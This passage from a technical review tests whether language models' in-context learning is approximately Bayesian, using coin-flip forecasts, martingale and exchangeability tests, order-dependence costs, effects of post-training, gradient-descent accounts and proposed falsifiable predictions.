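Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations to poor priors rather than faulty updates, and they describe the model's discounting of old flips as slight. That is hard to reconcile with the tuned Llama model, for which the latest flip eventually makes up more than half of the total count. A Bayesian who expects the bias to change also discounts old flips (see the fifth section), but a memory of two flips is far too short for a coin whose bias changes once in 100 flips.

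Instruction tuning shortened the memory of Gemma and Llama, which they describe as the general pattern, but it more than tripled the length of Mistral's.

### Tests from 2026

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 100 flips of a coin with bias 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and after each flip it predicted the next one. Forecasts for the three coins moved apart as the flips accumulated, more clearly in larger models. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

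Small models also sometimes gave visibly different forecasts for the same flips depending on whether the flips arrived one at a time in a conversation or together in a single prompt. A Bayesian would treat the two as the same evidence, unless the format itself was informative.

In another test, the models read a user's ratings of 50 films, with the titles removed, and had to work out which of four types the user belonged to. They also had to predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but didn't reliably turn this into better predictions. For a Bayesian, the probabilities of the types determine the prediction, so these models at least failed to combine the two steps properly. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because the models received only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian reference used the full distributions.)

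In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 answered the same question many times in a row, with their earlier answers left in the context. In the paper's example, the average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Drift decreased when the prompt began with a few answers the model had given independently, or when further training rewarded consistency between early and late forecasts.

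Less drift didn't always mean better forecasts. On one set of commonsense questions, adding five independent answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 78%, matching its accuracy when it answered directly. But its calibration error also rose, from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

A predictor can satisfy the martingale property without using the question at all. Suppose it gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers so far. After six A's and four B's, it gives A a probability of 0.6. This becomes 7/11 if the next answer is A and 6/11 if it is B, and the average, weighted by the predictor's own probabilities, is still 0.6. A forecast that settles down may therefore only show that the model has started copying its own earlier answers.

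### Coins are not text

A failed martingale test shows that a model doesn't treat the data as exchangeable. Falck and colleagues point out that exchangeable forecasts are equivalent to Bayesian inference over sources with independent observations, so the failures are direct evidence against that kind of inference, but they don't rule out Bayesian inference with a broader prior. In written text, order usually matters, lists come to an end, and people who invent coin flips may alternate too often. A prior learned from text should give some weight to sources with these patterns, so its forecasts could drift during a long list.

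The initial preference for heads may also be an accurate forecast of text. If writers report heads 70% of the time after a certain phrase, the Bayes-optimal text predictor gives heads a probability of 70%, regardless of how often real coins land heads. Similarly, when a prompt asks for a prediction after 75 heads in 100 flips, most people would answer "heads". A model that gives heads a probability near 100% may be predicting that answer rather than estimating the coin's chance of landing heads, which could explain some of the overshooting in *BayesBench*.

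If we left the prior open, these replies could explain away almost any result, because some prior fits any set of forecasts (see the seventh section). They need independent evidence about what the training text contains or which prior the model has learned.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses the method from the fifth section to recover the learned prior of small transformers, letting them continue sequences with their own forecasts. For a coin predictor, continuing an empty prompt gives samples from its prior, and continuing a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros gives samples from its posterior. When the transformer was trained on coins with uniformly random biases, both sets of samples closely matched the exact prior and posterior.

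The method works only if the generated data are close to exchangeable, and Falck and colleagues found that language models violate exchangeability. A language model's long continuations may therefore reflect accumulated drift as much as they reflect any prior.

### The cost of depending on order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact test and measure how much the failures increase log loss. Suppose the Bayesian forecast of heads is 0.6, but a model gives 0.5 for one ordering of the flips and 0.7 for another. The average of the two forecasts equals the Bayesian forecast. Using a single ordering gives a log loss about 0.03 bits higher on average than the Bayesian forecast, and all of that increase comes from the dependence on order.

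After 256 flips, Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had losses 0.020 and 0.011 bits per forecast higher than a Bayesian's. (These figures include a small adjustment that keeps any forecast from reaching zero.) Almost any sensible method predicts well after 256 flips, so even small gaps matter. By a rough calculation, the smaller model does only as well as a Bayesian who counted about 30 of the flips, and the larger only as well as one who counted about 50, so both make useful forecasts but waste most of the evidence.

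Chlon and colleagues trace the dependence on order to the *positional encoding*, which gives a transformer each token's position in the sequence. This explains how the errors arise, but they are still departures from Bayesian inference. A transformer could learn to ignore position among coin flips if doing so reduced its training loss enough. Training on text usually favors using position, since reordering words tends to change their meaning.

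### Training after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, and the proof about log loss doesn't cover other objectives, such as maximising reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model earns a point for each correct guess about a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. It will be right 75% of the time if it always guesses heads, but only 62.5% of the time if it guesses heads with probability 0.75. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of answering "heads" towards 100%, even if the model has inferred the coin's bias correctly.

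This could also explain the extreme forecasts of larger models, but *BayesBench* tested only instruction-tuned models, so it can't separate the effects of size and further training. Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is one reason the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on coins, but those models differ in many other ways. The discount factors above compare versions of the same model, but the differences between versions don't all go in the same direction. A clean test would apply each kind of further training to the same base model and measure the forecasts before and after.

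### In-context learning as gradient descent

Another explanation of in-context learning is that a transformer's layers run an optimisation algorithm on the examples in the prompt. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows how attention layers can implement gradient descent, and reports strong evidence that transformers trained on simple regression tasks learn this construction. Deeper transformers learned an accelerated version of gradient descent. On this account, gradient descent improves an estimate held in the transformer's activations.

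Researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use to learn in context. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies versions of gradient descent that rescale each step to suit the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error to choose its steps.

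Any of these algorithms can produce the Bayesian answer. Take the one-weight regression problem from the seventh section, with a single example $x=1$, $y=0.3$, a noise variance of 0.25 and a standard normal prior. The posterior mean of the slope $w$ minimises

$$\frac{(0.3-w)^2}{2\times0.25}+\frac{w^2}{2},$$

where the second term comes from the prior. The minimum is at $w=0.24$. Gradient descent that starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1 gives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.21 after one, two and three steps, and it approaches 0.24. A second-order method gets there in a single step, because it uses the curvature to choose the right step size.

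For linear regression with Gaussian noise, the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts mostly explain different things. The Bayesian account describes which output minimises the training loss, and the gradient-descent account describes how the layers might compute it. Gradient descent doesn't by itself determine the prior, which depends on what it minimises, where it starts and when it stops, all of which are set during training.

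The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts compete when they predict different outputs. If each layer performs one step of gradient descent, a shallow transformer should stop short of the posterior mean by a predictable amount. Their predictions differ more when there are only a few training tasks. In that setting, Raventós and colleagues' transformers came close to the Bayesian memorising predictor from the seventh section, which ordinary gradient descent on a linear regression doesn't produce. The Bayesian account therefore covers more cases, while the algorithmic one can explain how a network with too few layers fails.

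Both kinds of evidence come mostly from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Language models may combine several algorithms, and if a model's output matched that of one algorithm on regression, this wouldn't show which algorithms the model uses for text.

### Predictions that could turn out false

The theory makes testable claims about language models if we specify the training text and the sources that it contains.

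Before fine-tuning, a model's predictions should match the frequencies in its training text. If the training data is public, researchers could count how often "heads" and "tails" follow common phrases about coin flips and compare those frequencies with the model's probabilities. A large mismatch on a common phrase would mean the model is far from the optimum even where it had plenty of data, while a mismatch on a rare phrase would be less informative.

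If in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, changing the training text should change it in a predictable way. One could train two identical models on the same documents, except for a small set of coin-flip records. The first model's records would come from coins with uniformly random probabilities of heads, and the second's from an equal mix of coins with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. After ten heads in 20 flips, presented in the same format, the Bayesian forecast of heads is 0.50 for both models, but one more head should raise it to 0.52 for the first and 0.68 for the second. If both models had learned their records well and still updated alike, the Bayesian account would have failed this test.

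A single prior should also explain a model's forecasts across many histories. Researchers could specify a family of sources, including coins whose bias changes, and fit a prior over them to the model's forecasts on half of the sequences. The fitted prior should predict the model's forecasts on the other half better than a non-Bayesian rule with the same number of adjustable constants. Discounted counting would be a good rule to compare against, since it fits some models' forecasts well.

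Finally, larger and better-trained base models should come closer to the Bayesian forecast on kinds of text that are common in training. In existing coin tests, the larger Qwen model lost less than the smaller one, but the largest Pythia model often did worse, and larger models in *BayesBench* overshot. These tests don't settle the matter, because long lists of coin flips are probably rare in training text, and the theory guarantees little for rare tasks.
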